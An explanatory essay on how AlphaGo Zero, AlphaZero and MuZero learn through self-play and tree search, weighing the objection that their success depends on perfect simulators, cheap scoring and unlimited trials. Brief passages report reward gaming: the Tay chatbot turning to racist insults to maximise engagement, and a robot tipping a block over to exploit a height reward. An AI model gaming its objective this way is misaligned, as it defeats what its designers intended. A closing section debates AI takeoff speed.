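# How far AlphaZero's success extends beyond games with perfect simulators and cheap verification

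## How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned from the rules alone

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are game-playing programs that the London AI company DeepMind published in 2017 and 2018. AlphaGo Zero plays Go, and AlphaZero extends a more general version of the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. Both use reinforcement learning, which is machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to receive more of it. Neither program studied human games. Each began with random moves, practised by playing against copies of itself (self-play), and within hours or days was beating the strongest programs then available.

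AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. Experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away (Plaat 2026, *Learning to Play*). AlphaGo had started by imitating human players, a step that AlphaGo Zero dropped. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would work on other structured problems, such as protein folding or the search for new materials. The usual objection is that a board game provides exact rules, an instant and correct score, and unlimited practice, while most problems provide none of these. Assessing that objection requires knowing where the method uses the rules, the score and the practice.

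### The terms, on one Go position

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones come off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point next to them. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

A simulator is a program that takes a position and a move and returns the next position. For example, if a lone white stone in Go has black stones on three of its four sides and Black plays on the fourth, the simulator returns a position with the new black stone added, the white stone removed, and White to move. A programmer can write a simulator for Go directly from the rules, so it is perfect, meaning that it always returns the position that would result on a real board.

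The policy is a list of probabilities, one per move, that estimates which moves are worth playing. Here it might give 60% to the capture, 10% to a move in an open corner, and spread the rest across the other moves. The value is a single number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win) that estimates how the game will end for the player to move. One neural network produces both. The reward comes only at the end of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Capturing the stone earns no reward in itself, which is appropriate because a Go player can often give up stones in one place to gain more in another.

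Tree search checks the policy's first guess by looking ahead. The program tries a move in the simulator, then a reply, then a reply to that, and the possible futures branch like a tree. Nobody can search the whole tree: with about 361 moves to choose from and up to 300 turns, it has something like 361³⁰⁰ branches. AlphaGo Zero grows only a small part of it, with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe it, each simulation walks down from the current position and at every step picks the move *a* with the highest

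Q(s,a) + k · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value found so far below that move, and P(s,a) is the policy's probability for it. N(s,a) counts the earlier simulations that took the move, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and k is a constant. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the simulator supplies it, the network evaluates it once, and the program uses the result to update the averages along the path.

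Suppose, for illustration, that k is 1.5 and 100 simulations have run. Eighty of them took the capture and averaged a value of 0.10, so the capture's score is 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.21. Four took the corner move and averaged only 0.05, but the corner's score is 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.35, so the next simulation goes there. If the positions there turn out well, the average rises and more simulations follow. If they turn out badly, the bonus shrinks with each visit and the search gradually returns to the capture. When the search stops, each move's share of the visits serves as its probability in a new policy, which is usually much stronger than the network's own.

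### The training loop

Training starts from random weights, so the first policies and values are random. The same network plays both colours in each practice game. In each position, the network outputs its policy p and value v, the search runs 1,600 simulations, and the visit counts give the improved policy π. For the first 30 moves of the game, the program picks moves at random in proportion to their visit counts, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move. Random noise added to p at the current position gives every move a chance of being tried in the search.

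When the game is over, the rules determine the winner, and the program attaches the result z (+1 or −1, from the point of view of the player to move) to every position of that game. Each position then carries a board, a π and a z. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the value estimate was far from the actual result. The second is large when the network gave low probability to moves the search preferred. The third keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. AlphaGo Zero trained on positions from its latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it for self-play if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero skipped this contest and always used its latest weights for self-play.

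*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out that the search provides a policy target immediately in every position, while the value target exists only when the game has ended. A 200-move game therefore yields 200 improved policies but only one result, which is used as the value target for all 200 positions. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt the system, explains on the Dwarkesh Podcast that even in a lost game the search offers a better move at each turn, so nobody has to work out which of the 200 moves lost it. The network learns to produce without searching what the search needed 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search starts from there.

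Jang adds that the search isn't guaranteed to improve on the raw policy. The search averages the network's values, so if those are wrong about late positions, the errors travel up the tree and the search can choose worse moves than the policy would alone. Early in training the policy is useless, and the network mainly learns to predict the winner from nearly full boards. Accurate values then spread backwards to earlier positions, and the whole process depends on the scores of finished games.

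### A score without a judge

The score in ordinary Go depends on the players' judgment, so a program cannot simply compute it. Human players stop once they agree how the game will go. They also agree which stones are dead (still on the board but beyond rescue), then remove them and count. If they disagree, they play on. Reaching agreement takes skill that a network with random weights lacks.

DeepMind's self-play used the Tromp-Taylor rules, a set of ten short rules given in *The game of Go*. A player's score is the number of her stones on the board plus the number of empty points that reach only her colour. An empty point reaches a colour if a path of neighbouring empty points leads from it to a stone of that colour. No stone counts as dead until it is captured, so a few lines of code can score any board.

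If players stop too early, the Tromp-Taylor score can differ from the one human players would agree on. *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Alberta, works through a game on a two-by-three board. Black has two stones and two empty points that reach only Black, White has one stone, and by the literal count Black wins by 3. If both players agree that the white stone is dead, Black wins by 6, which is also the result of perfect play from there. The two scores match only when the players go on to capture what they can. Self-play encourages a program to make these captures, because passing too soon loses points and sometimes the game.

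Silver and colleagues did not use human scoring systems in training because human scores are not well defined if the game stops before the boundaries between territories are settled. They used Chinese rules, a human system, for all tournament and evaluation games, and AlphaGo Zero also won under those rules. Verification, or judging whether an attempt succeeded, was therefore fast, automatic and repeatable, and the score matched what people wanted from a Go player. People still had to design the verification to do this, but Go made that easy.

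To save computation, the program resigned games that looked lost. DeepMind had it play 10% of games to the end regardless, to measure how often it would have resigned a game it could have won, and kept that rate below 5%.

### Results and cost

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the match conditions used in Seoul, running on four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) against its opponent's 48. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was beating it within the first day of training. A second run, with a larger network and 40 days of training, produced a program that beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, which had itself beaten top professionals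 60–0 online.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues published AlphaZero's final results a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They matched it against the champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, and against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

| Run | Training time | Self-play games | Simulations per move | Match result |
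|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 3 days | 4.9 million | 1,600 | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | 40 days | 29 million | 1,600 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 800 | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 800 | 91.2% of games won against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | 140 million | 800 | 61% of games won against AlphaGo Zero |

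The table's Go row uses figures from the later version of the paper. The 2017 preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), gives 34 hours and 21 million games for the same number of training steps. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, noticed the discrepancy and asked whether it was a typo. The chess and shogi figures are the same in both versions.

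AlphaZero's short training times also required a lot of hardware. Its self-play ran on 5,000 TPUs, and 16 newer ones trained the network. A single self-play chip would have needed about five years to do the work of nine hours of chess training, and about 178 years for the 13 days of Go. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) points out that the AlphaGo Zero paper does not state how many machines generated the games, so the same calculation is impossible for that system. Tian, Ma and colleagues' own open version of AlphaZero, built at Facebook, played 20 million games on 2,000 GPUs and became superhuman after nine days. Jang estimates that a rebuild now costs a few thousand dollars in rented computing, where it once took a research team and millions of dollars.

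### Played moves and simulated moves

The AlphaGo Zero paper reports 4.9 million practice games in the three-day run, with 1,600 simulations per move. It gives a maximum game length of 722 moves but no average. Human professional games average a little over 200 moves, so 200 is a reasonable estimate, though it may be low because the program plays games out to the last capture.

4,900,000 games × 200 moves ≈ 1 billion played moves

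1 billion played moves × 1,600 simulations ≈ 1.6 trillion simulated moves

The second line counts one move per simulation because each simulation adds about one new position to the tree. At one second per move, the played moves would take about 31 years and the simulated moves about 50,000 years. Assuming the same game length, AlphaZero's Go run would take about 890 years for the played moves and 710,000 years for the simulated moves.

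DeepMind fitted the billion searches into three days by running many at once. Each search took about 0.4 seconds, so running them one after another would have taken more than 12 years. Finishing in 72 hours meant running about 1,500 at a time.

Played moves and simulated moves require different things of a simulator. Played moves require only a world that runs forwards and ends in a score. A physical board would be enough, given 31 years, or thousands of boards used at once. Simulated moves also require a way to go back, because the search tries a move, returns to exactly the same position and tries another, hundreds of times before the program chooses a move to play. A physical process cannot be rewound like this. A patient who has taken one drug, for example, cannot return to the morning before and take a different one. Lookahead therefore needs a model, either written from the rules or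 learned from experience. It depends much less on scoring by the rules, which applies only to simulations that reach the end of a game. The search uses the network's value estimate for the rest.

AlphaGo Zero also uses lookahead search when it plays after training. The version trained for 40 days had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without search, it was still nearly as strong as the first AlphaGo, which rated 3,144 and beat the European champion in 2015. But its network had learned from the search's choices, so a system trained without lookahead would probably rate below 3,055.

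A system can handle lookahead and practice games differently. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, looked ahead in a learned model but still played its practice games under the real rules. Doing the same in the three-day Go run would have removed more than 99.9% of the calls to the simulator, though the billion played moves would still have needed it.

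## The objection, premise by premise

### Early statements

On the day DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (October 2017) that it wasn't clear how well the method would carry over to other problems. Axios contrasted Go's defined rules with a busy street, where a self-driving car meets unpredictable pedestrians and ambiguous shadows. Domingos also pointed out that the program played roughly 5 million practice games, far more than Lee Sedol played to become a champion. Even ten games a day for 30 years is only about 110,000. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) added that many practical problems take too much computing to simulate, or have less clear rules.

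A few months later, Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) gave a fuller version of the objection. "Games are a very, very unusual thing," Domingos told the magazine. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley who used AI to control robot arms, said that all the results had come in "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". Simulators for robot arms model the basic physics but miss the details of how surfaces touch, so a robot learning to screw on a bottle cap also needs practice with real bottles. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, wrote that a perfect model differs hugely from a learned, estimated one, especially when reality is complex.

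The magazine also raised the problem of scoring. A self-driving car should deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and give human life its proper weight in uncertain situations. Such performance is much harder to score than a win or a loss. Even a goal that is easy to measure can be the wrong one. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot whose objective was to engage people. Domingos said that racist insults turned out to engage people best, and Microsoft took Tay offline in less than a day.

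Andrey Kurenkov, a graduate student at Stanford, gave the longest list of what made Go easy. In *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (The Gradient, 2018), he wrote that Go has every property that helps a learning system. Chance plays no part, the player sees the whole board, the rules are fully known, and simulating and scoring a game takes little computation. In his view, the only hard thing about Go is the number of possible moves. He concluded that predictions of imminent human-level AI could be dismissed if they rested only on AlphaGo's success.

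### The argument in steps

The critics' shared argument has four steps. People often attach a fifth, about intelligence in general:

1. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero succeeded at tasks with known rules, instant correct scores and unlimited trials.
2. The method's power came from these conditions.
3. Open-world tasks lack them.
4. So the speed of learning in Go does not predict the speed of learning elsewhere.
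5. Further, any intelligence, however strong, will be held back where data are slow to arrive.

Step 1 is true of Go, chess and shogi. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, a 2018 essay that Alex Irpan wrote while working on robotics at Google, gives good evidence for step 2. Irpan compared two ways of playing Atari games. DeepMind's DQN learned from long practice and chose its actions without looking ahead. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search had no training, but it could try out actions in the game's own software, a perfect simulator, and it easily outscored DQN. Irpan found something similar with simulated robots. DeepMind had trained some to run and jump over obstacles, using what he took to be about 6,400 hours of processor time. An older program that planned its movements in the physics simulator, with no training, produced behaviour he thought compared well with DeepMind's.

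Systems without a simulator to search depended heavily on unlimited trials. Rainbow DQN, an improved version of DQN, needed about 18 million frames of each Atari game, or 83 hours of play, before its median score across 57 games matched a human's. Most people learn to play one of these games within a few minutes.

But the conditions cannot fully explain AlphaZero's success, because they held long before 2017. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel at IBM wrote a draughts program that learned partly by playing itself. In the 1990s, Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, brought a self-taught backgammon program to expert level. Go had the same exact rules and computable score throughout those decades, yet Go programs could not beat top professionals. By 2017, the networks, the training method and the amount of computing had changed. Step 2 is therefore right only if it means that the method depended on the conditions,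 not that they were enough.

Kurenkov's own examples also suggest that some items on his list matter less than others. Dota 2 is a team video game with continuous action, in which players cannot see the whole map. OpenAI's programs learned it by self-play and beat a team of human players, after thousands of years of game time on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores. Dota 2 lacks most of the properties that make Go simple, but it is still easy to simulate and has a clear winner.

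Step 3 is close to true by definition, since an open-world task has rules that are not fully known, outcomes that are slow or disputed, and a limited number of trials. The factual question is which tasks fit that description, and how closely. Step 4 follows from the first three in a modest sense. If progress in Go was fast for reasons absent elsewhere, we can infer little from it about progress on other tasks, which might still be fast for other reasons.

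### Whether the conditions are necessary

In the strong version of the objection, all three conditions are necessary, so a system that lacks any of them cannot quickly become superhuman. In the weak version, progress slows as the conditions fail. One counterexample would refute the strong version, but testing the weak version requires measuring how much progress slows.

Irpan held the weak version. He looked at the successes of reinforcement learning up to early 2018 and listed five properties that make learning easier:

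- The system can generate almost unlimited experience.
- Researchers can simplify the problem first, as OpenAI did when its early Dota 2 program played only one character against a copy of the same character.
- The system can learn by self-play.
- The reward is clear, learnable and hard to game.
- If designers have to add intermediate rewards, these come often and soon after the action that earned them.

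He wrote that learning requires none of these, although having more of them is better. In one of his examples, a good reward made up for scarce trials. Google researchers used reinforcement learning to design neural networks, and each trial meant training a whole network. The system still found a state-of-the-art design after 12,800 trials, whereas other tasks had needed millions of examples. The reward was the finished network's accuracy, which was what the designers wanted, and it reflected even a one-point improvement.

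AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is a clearer counterexample to the strong version. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) said that finding the structure of a single protein by experiment can take years. AlphaFold had no perfect simulator of folding and could not get new structures on demand to train on. It learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined over decades, and in 2020 it reached atomic accuracy in the field's standard competition. The learning was fast because the slow experiments were already finished, so this case doesn't show that AI can do without them.

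Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, now uses a relaxed form of the three conditions to choose problems. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) describes what he looks for: an enormous space of possible solutions, a clear objective, and either enough data to learn a model of that space or a simulator that can generate more, ideally both. The makers of AlphaGo therefore agree with their critics that the score and the source of experience matter, but they don't require exact rules or unlimited trials.

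Lookahead can also work without a perfect simulator if someone finds a suitable description of the task. Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, considered a robot that has to reach a distant point in a building it has never seen. The robot cannot look ahead as AlphaZero does because it doesn't know where the unseen walls are, and more computing power can't supply that information. Stein and his colleagues at MIT described the building more coarsely, treating each boundary between explored and unexplored space as a possible action that would either reach the goal or leave the robot to try another boundary. A learned model estimated each action's chance of success, and a tree search chose the action expected to require the least travel. In simulation, the robot learned to avoid offices that were probably dead ends and reached its goal much sooner. But people had chosen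 the description, and Stein conceded that it would be useless if the robot had to wash dishes.

Domingos, Finn and Bengio all expressed doubts that fit the weak version. Kurenkov came closer to the strong one, writing that harder achievements might be impossible for systems that learn from reward alone. But his main complaint was that such systems start with no prior knowledge. He thought AI systems should get help comparable to what a person learning Go gets from reading the rules, taking advice and remembering similar games.

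### Six kinds of work compared

The table rates six kinds of work on each condition. The ratings describe the tasks, not how well current AI performs them.

| Work | Known rules | Instant, correct score | Unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theorem proving in Lean | Yes | Yes, if the theorem is stated correctly | Mostly: attempts are cheap, but practice needs a supply of theorems |
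| Software | Mostly: code runs exactly, but users and outside systems are unpredictable | Partly: tests are fast but incomplete | Mostly: a program can run again from the same state |
| Robot grasping | Partly: simulators cover basic physics better than touch | Mostly: sensors can check a lift, but a badly chosen measure misleads | Partly: many in simulation, few on real robots |
| Drug development | No: much of the biology is unknown | No: results in patients take years | No: trials are slow, costly and risky |
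| Running a company | No | No: profits come late and depend partly on luck | No: each decision happens once |

Theorem proving is the closest to Go. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. *NanoProof* (2026) describes a prover with a search adapted from AlphaZero. A network proposes a step, and Lean either rejects it or returns the goals that remain. If the step is to argue by induction, two goals remain, the first case and the step from one case to the next, and the prover must prove both. Lean therefore gives the exact result of each step, as the rules of Go do for each move. The reward is usually just whether the finished proof passes, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) explains. It also notes that AlphaProof, a DeepMind prover with an AlphaZero-style value network, reached silver-medal level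 at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad together with a separate geometry program. Checking an argument in ordinary language is much harder, which is why DeepMind moved the problem into Lean, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). But in Go, self-play keeps supplying suitable practice because the opponent improves along with the system, whereas NanoProof draws its theorems from an existing collection.

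Software, like Lean, has exact rules because a computer runs the code exactly as written. The score is less reliable, because tests cover only the behaviour someone thought to check, and a program can pass all of them and still be insecure or do something nobody wanted. Developers can sometimes prove in Lean that a program meets a specification, but someone still has to write a specification that matches what users need.

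Grasping can be harder to score than it looks, even though a camera or a pressure sensor can tell whether an object has left the table. Irpan describes a team that wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one. To encourage lifting, the researchers rewarded the robot for the height of the red block's bottom face. One version of the system learned to tip the block over, which raised that face without lifting the block. A reward given only for a finished stack would have avoided this, but Irpan warns that such rewards are often too rare to learn from.

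In drug development, none of the three conditions holds. The technology writer Kevin Kelly stresses in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, that experiments on living things take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Hassabis hopes to build a virtual cell, a simulation good enough for researchers to explore ideas orders of magnitude faster than in a laboratory, and to use the laboratory only to validate the results. That would improve the ratings for rules and trials, but the final score would still have to come from patients.

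A company can at least measure results such as profit and market share, but these are poor guides to which decision was right. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization* points out that lessons from one manager may not hold under another, and that people give more weight to feedback that is close in time and place. For example, a cost cut shows up in this quarter's accounts, while the customers it drives away may leave over several years. Luck also makes it harder to learn from results. *Learning in a noisy world* describes a planned experiment with 800 people to compare learning after a lucky success with learning after an unlucky failure, and predicts that people learn less after the lucky success.

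If the weak version is right, AI should advance fastest in the upper rows of the table and slowest in the lower ones. It doesn't imply how large the gap should be. A virtual cell or a better way of scoring software would move the corresponding row up.

### The premise that step 5 needs

Step 5 cannot follow from the first four steps alone, because it covers every possible intelligence, including ones that learn in quite different ways, and those steps only describe what one family of methods did with very large amounts of practice. The argument also needs the premise that important open-world tasks require a large amount of new data that is slow to collect, however well a system chooses its experiments and interprets the results.

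AlphaGo Zero's practice games do not support that premise, because they show how much experience was enough for one method, not the minimum that any method would need. Lee Sedol became a champion after playing far fewer games, with the help of teachers and centuries of recorded play.

Whether the added premise is true also doesn't depend on Go. Kelly argued for it in April 2017, six months before AlphaGo Zero appeared. He calls the opposite belief "thinkism", the idea that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He writes that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider, and that no one could work out how the human body functions just by reading existing research. Simulations help pick out promising ideas, but they run faster than reality only by leaving things out, and checking what they left out takes calendar time. François Chollet,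 an AI researcher then at Google, argued later that year that our environment, rather than our brains, is currently the bottleneck to our intelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that any general learner needs some experience of a specific problem, but wrote that this doesn't mean the learner needs a lot of it, or that gathering it takes three decades rather than three days.

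His example of coin flips shows how the amount can depend on the learner. A simple statistical rule, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Better reasoning gets more out of the same data. Suppose 16 flips alternate perfectly between heads and tails, so that M and N are both 8. The rule gives heads a 9/18, or 50%, chance on the next flip, but a person who notices the pattern is nearly certain of heads.

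Other cases leave less room for improvement. Suppose instead that each flip independently has a 73% chance of landing heads, and the learner has to estimate that chance from the flips alone. The typical error after n flips is about √(0.73 × 0.27 / n), which is 13 percentage points after 12 flips and 3 points after 200. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 2,000 flips, and a better learning method can't lower that number unless the learner has another source of information about the coin. Measuring how often a drug works in patients is closer to this second case. Choosing which molecule to test may be closer to the first, if there is a pattern to find.

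Kelly and Yudkowsky disagree less than their tone suggests. Kelly accepts that AI will significantly accelerate discovery and denies only that the results will be instant. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, with computers to use but no new experiments in physics or biology, and suggests their progress might speed up only 50 times. Both therefore expect delays outside the mind to reduce the gain from faster thinking. They disagree about how much, and in 2017 neither had measurements to settle it.

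### Why it mattered for takeoff

AlphaGo Zero's speed became evidence in a dispute about how fast and how local takeoff would be. Takeoff is the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it is local if a single system or company pulls far ahead of everyone else. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky cited the program against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected progress to depend on knowledge and components from many companies. Yudkowsky pointed out that one laboratory with a simple design had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and surpassed it in three days. He granted that Go is a closed system, but replied that this would protect against rapid gains elsewhere only if the world contains many facts that even very fast thinkers cannot learn quickly. The objection limits what the three days show about speed, because AlphaGo Zero played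 about a billion moves in that time. At ten seconds per attempt, a billion grasps by one real robot would take more than 300 years. The objection also limits what the result shows about locality. DeepMind could generate all its experience on its own computers, while a drug developer needs hospitals, patients and regulators that it doesn't control. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, said in *Self-taught, 'superhuman' AI now even smarter* (2017) that people, not software, had supplied the insights that made AlphaGo Zero better, and that he would start to worry when that changed. None of this shows that takeoff would be slow, because that conclusion requires the premise missing from step 5.

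## Known rules: what MuZero learned for itself and what it was still given

DeepMind built MuZero, first described in 2019, to plan where nobody has supplied the rules. It keeps AlphaZero's tree search but replaces the simulator inside that search with a learned model. David Silver, who worked on both systems, said in the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube* that in the real world "no-one gives us a rulebook for how it works". He said that MuZero could discover the rules by trial and error and then plan with them. That would remove the first of the objection's three conditions. But MuZero does without supplied rules only in lookahead, and it still uses them for its practice games, as AlphaZero did.

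### The learned model

AlphaZero's network judges positions that a simulator supplies. MuZero's search has no simulator, so its networks have to produce the future positions as well as judge them. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three functions:

- The representation function h turns the program's observations so far into a hidden state s₀, which is a block of numbers with no fixed meaning.
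- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ).
- The prediction function f turns a hidden state into a policy and a value: (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ).

In Go, h receives the last eight board positions. In Atari games it receives the last 32 screen images and the 32 actions that led to them, because an action doesn't always have a visible effect.

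When AlphaZero's search considers capturing the lone white stone, the simulator returns the new board. MuZero's h instead turns the current board into 256 grids of 19 by 19 numbers, about 92,000 in all. To consider the capture, the search passes these numbers to g, along with one more grid that has a 1 at the chosen point and 0 everywhere else. The function g returns another 92,000 numbers. A person may not be able to tell from them that the white stone is gone, but f should be able to turn them into a sensible policy for White's reply and an accurate value.

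The search otherwise works much as in AlphaZero. It picks moves with almost the same formula, and each simulation adds one new hidden state to the tree, with at most one call to g and one to f. Because players score points throughout an Atari game, the search adds the predicted rewards along each path to the value at its end, giving later rewards slightly less weight. It also rescales these totals to lie between 0 and 1, because rewards may be single points in one game and thousands in another.

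### Training over five steps

MuZero stores its latest million board games and trains on positions drawn from them at random. Suppose it draws the position after move 40. The function h turns that position into s₀. Then g receives the next five moves of the stored game, one at a time, and produces s₁ to s₅ without access to any of the boards that followed. At each of the six hidden states, f gives a policy and a value. Training compares these predictions with the record of the game and adjusts the weights θ of all three functions together to reduce

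l = Σ (k = 0 to 5) [ lʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + lᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + lᵖ(πₖ, pₖ) ] + c‖θ‖²

where k counts the moves after the drawn position.

The term lʳ measures the gap between the predicted reward r and the reward u that the game actually paid. Board games pay nothing before the end, so Schrittwieser and colleagues left this term out for them. The term lᵛ measures the gap between the predicted value v and a target z. In board games z is the final result, as in AlphaZero. An Atari game can last 30 minutes, so z there combines the next ten rewards with the search's own value estimate ν after the tenth:

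z₀ = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γ⁹u₁₀ + γ¹⁰ν₁₀

The discount γ is 0.997, so a reward ten steps away counts about 97% as much as an immediate one. The term lᵖ compares the predicted policy p with the search's policy π. Both lᵖ and the last term work as they did in AlphaGo Zero.

MuZero's training loss has no term that compares the hidden state with the board. A hidden state could omit half the stones without increasing the loss, as long as the rewards, policies and values computed from it matched their targets.

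### Value equivalence

*MuZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the paper's Nature version (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), uses an analogy to explain why the system models only what matters for planning: it is more useful to know that an umbrella will keep you dry than to model the pattern of raindrops. This idea is called value equivalence. A value-equivalent model may be wrong about what the world looks like, but planning with it gives the same answers as planning with the real environment.

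Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an exact definition. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to every state. The Bellman update of v at a state is

E[ r + γ·v(s′) ]

This update is the average, over the actions π might take and their results, of the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the next state s′. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every pair drawn from the two sets.

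The choice of sets matters. Suppose that going left in a maze game leads to a room with red walls, but a learned model predicts the same room with blue walls. If the program values both rooms at 0.6, the update is the same and the mistake does no harm. If the program later learns that red rooms have a hidden exit, and so are worth 0.9 while blue rooms are still worth 0.6, the unchanged model will undervalue going left.

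Every policy or value function added to the sets can rule out more models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that in the limit only the true dynamics remain. A small model can therefore be good enough for a few policies but not for all of them. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) connects the theory to MuZero by proving, under a modest smoothness assumption, that minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises the model's error about the long-run value of the policy that played the training games. The proof does not cover policies that the program has not tried.

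### How MuZero replaced the rules in the search

AlphaZero's search used the rules in three places, and Schrittwieser and colleagues found a substitute for each.

| Part of the search | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| The result of a move | The simulator returns the next position | The dynamics function returns the next hidden state |
| Legal moves | The simulator lists them at every position in the tree | The real game lists them for the current position only |
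| The end of the game | The simulator stops the search and gives the result | The search continues, and the value function should keep predicting the same result |

Deeper in the search tree, MuZero may consider illegal moves, but this rarely causes trouble because the training games contain only legal moves, and the network quickly learns to give the others very low probability. MuZero is also trained to treat a finished game as a state that never changes, whatever moves follow.

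Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, checked how this works in Gomoku, where the first player to line up five stones wins. They trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the board. In one search tree, a stone was placed on an occupied point, and in another line of the same tree White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The decoded boards were blurry in both places, but the value still correctly favoured Black after White's late five. Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten moves after the game had ended.

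### What the real game still supplied

MuZero never received the rules as code or text, but every game it learned from followed them. During training, an ordinary game program applied each chosen move to the board, listed the legal moves, ended the game and scored it. In board games, the search ran 800 simulations per move, so the program made one real move for about every 800 simulated ones.

MuZero's search goes back only to its own hidden states, so the real environment no longer has to return to earlier positions and only has to run forwards, as a robot or a factory does. Learning still requires the environment to run a very large number of times and produce a score. For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 to train the network.

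The 2019 version also could not represent chance, because its dynamics function returned a single next state for each action. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random events for future work and noted that the method did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

### Results in board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, while using less computation for each position in the search tree. It also set a record on the standard set of 57 Atari games. The table gives median scores, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. Playing times assume 60 frames a second.

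| System | Frames per game | Playing time per game | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, the previous record holder | 37.5 billion | 19.8 years | 1,921% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 10.6 years | 2,041% |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 39 days | 231% |
| LASER | 200 million | 39 days | 431% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 39 days | 731% |

R2D2, Rainbow and LASER learn without a model of the game. Reanalyze, a version of MuZero that learns more from each frame, searches stored positions again with its latest networks and uses the improved policies as targets in 80% of training updates. This takes computing time but no new play, because the search runs inside the learned model. Reanalyze used a hundredth of the experience that standard MuZero did, but scored lower. In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues later applied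 MuZero to learning from a fixed dataset as well as from live play.

Silver told the BBC that learning from less practice would suit a robot that is expensive to run. Thirty-nine days is still a lot of practice, and MuZero failed at some games even after ten years of it. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must explore for a long time before earning any points, and a model trained to predict rewards cannot guide a search towards rewards that the program has never found. MuZero scored 0 in that game, while the human tester scored 4,753.

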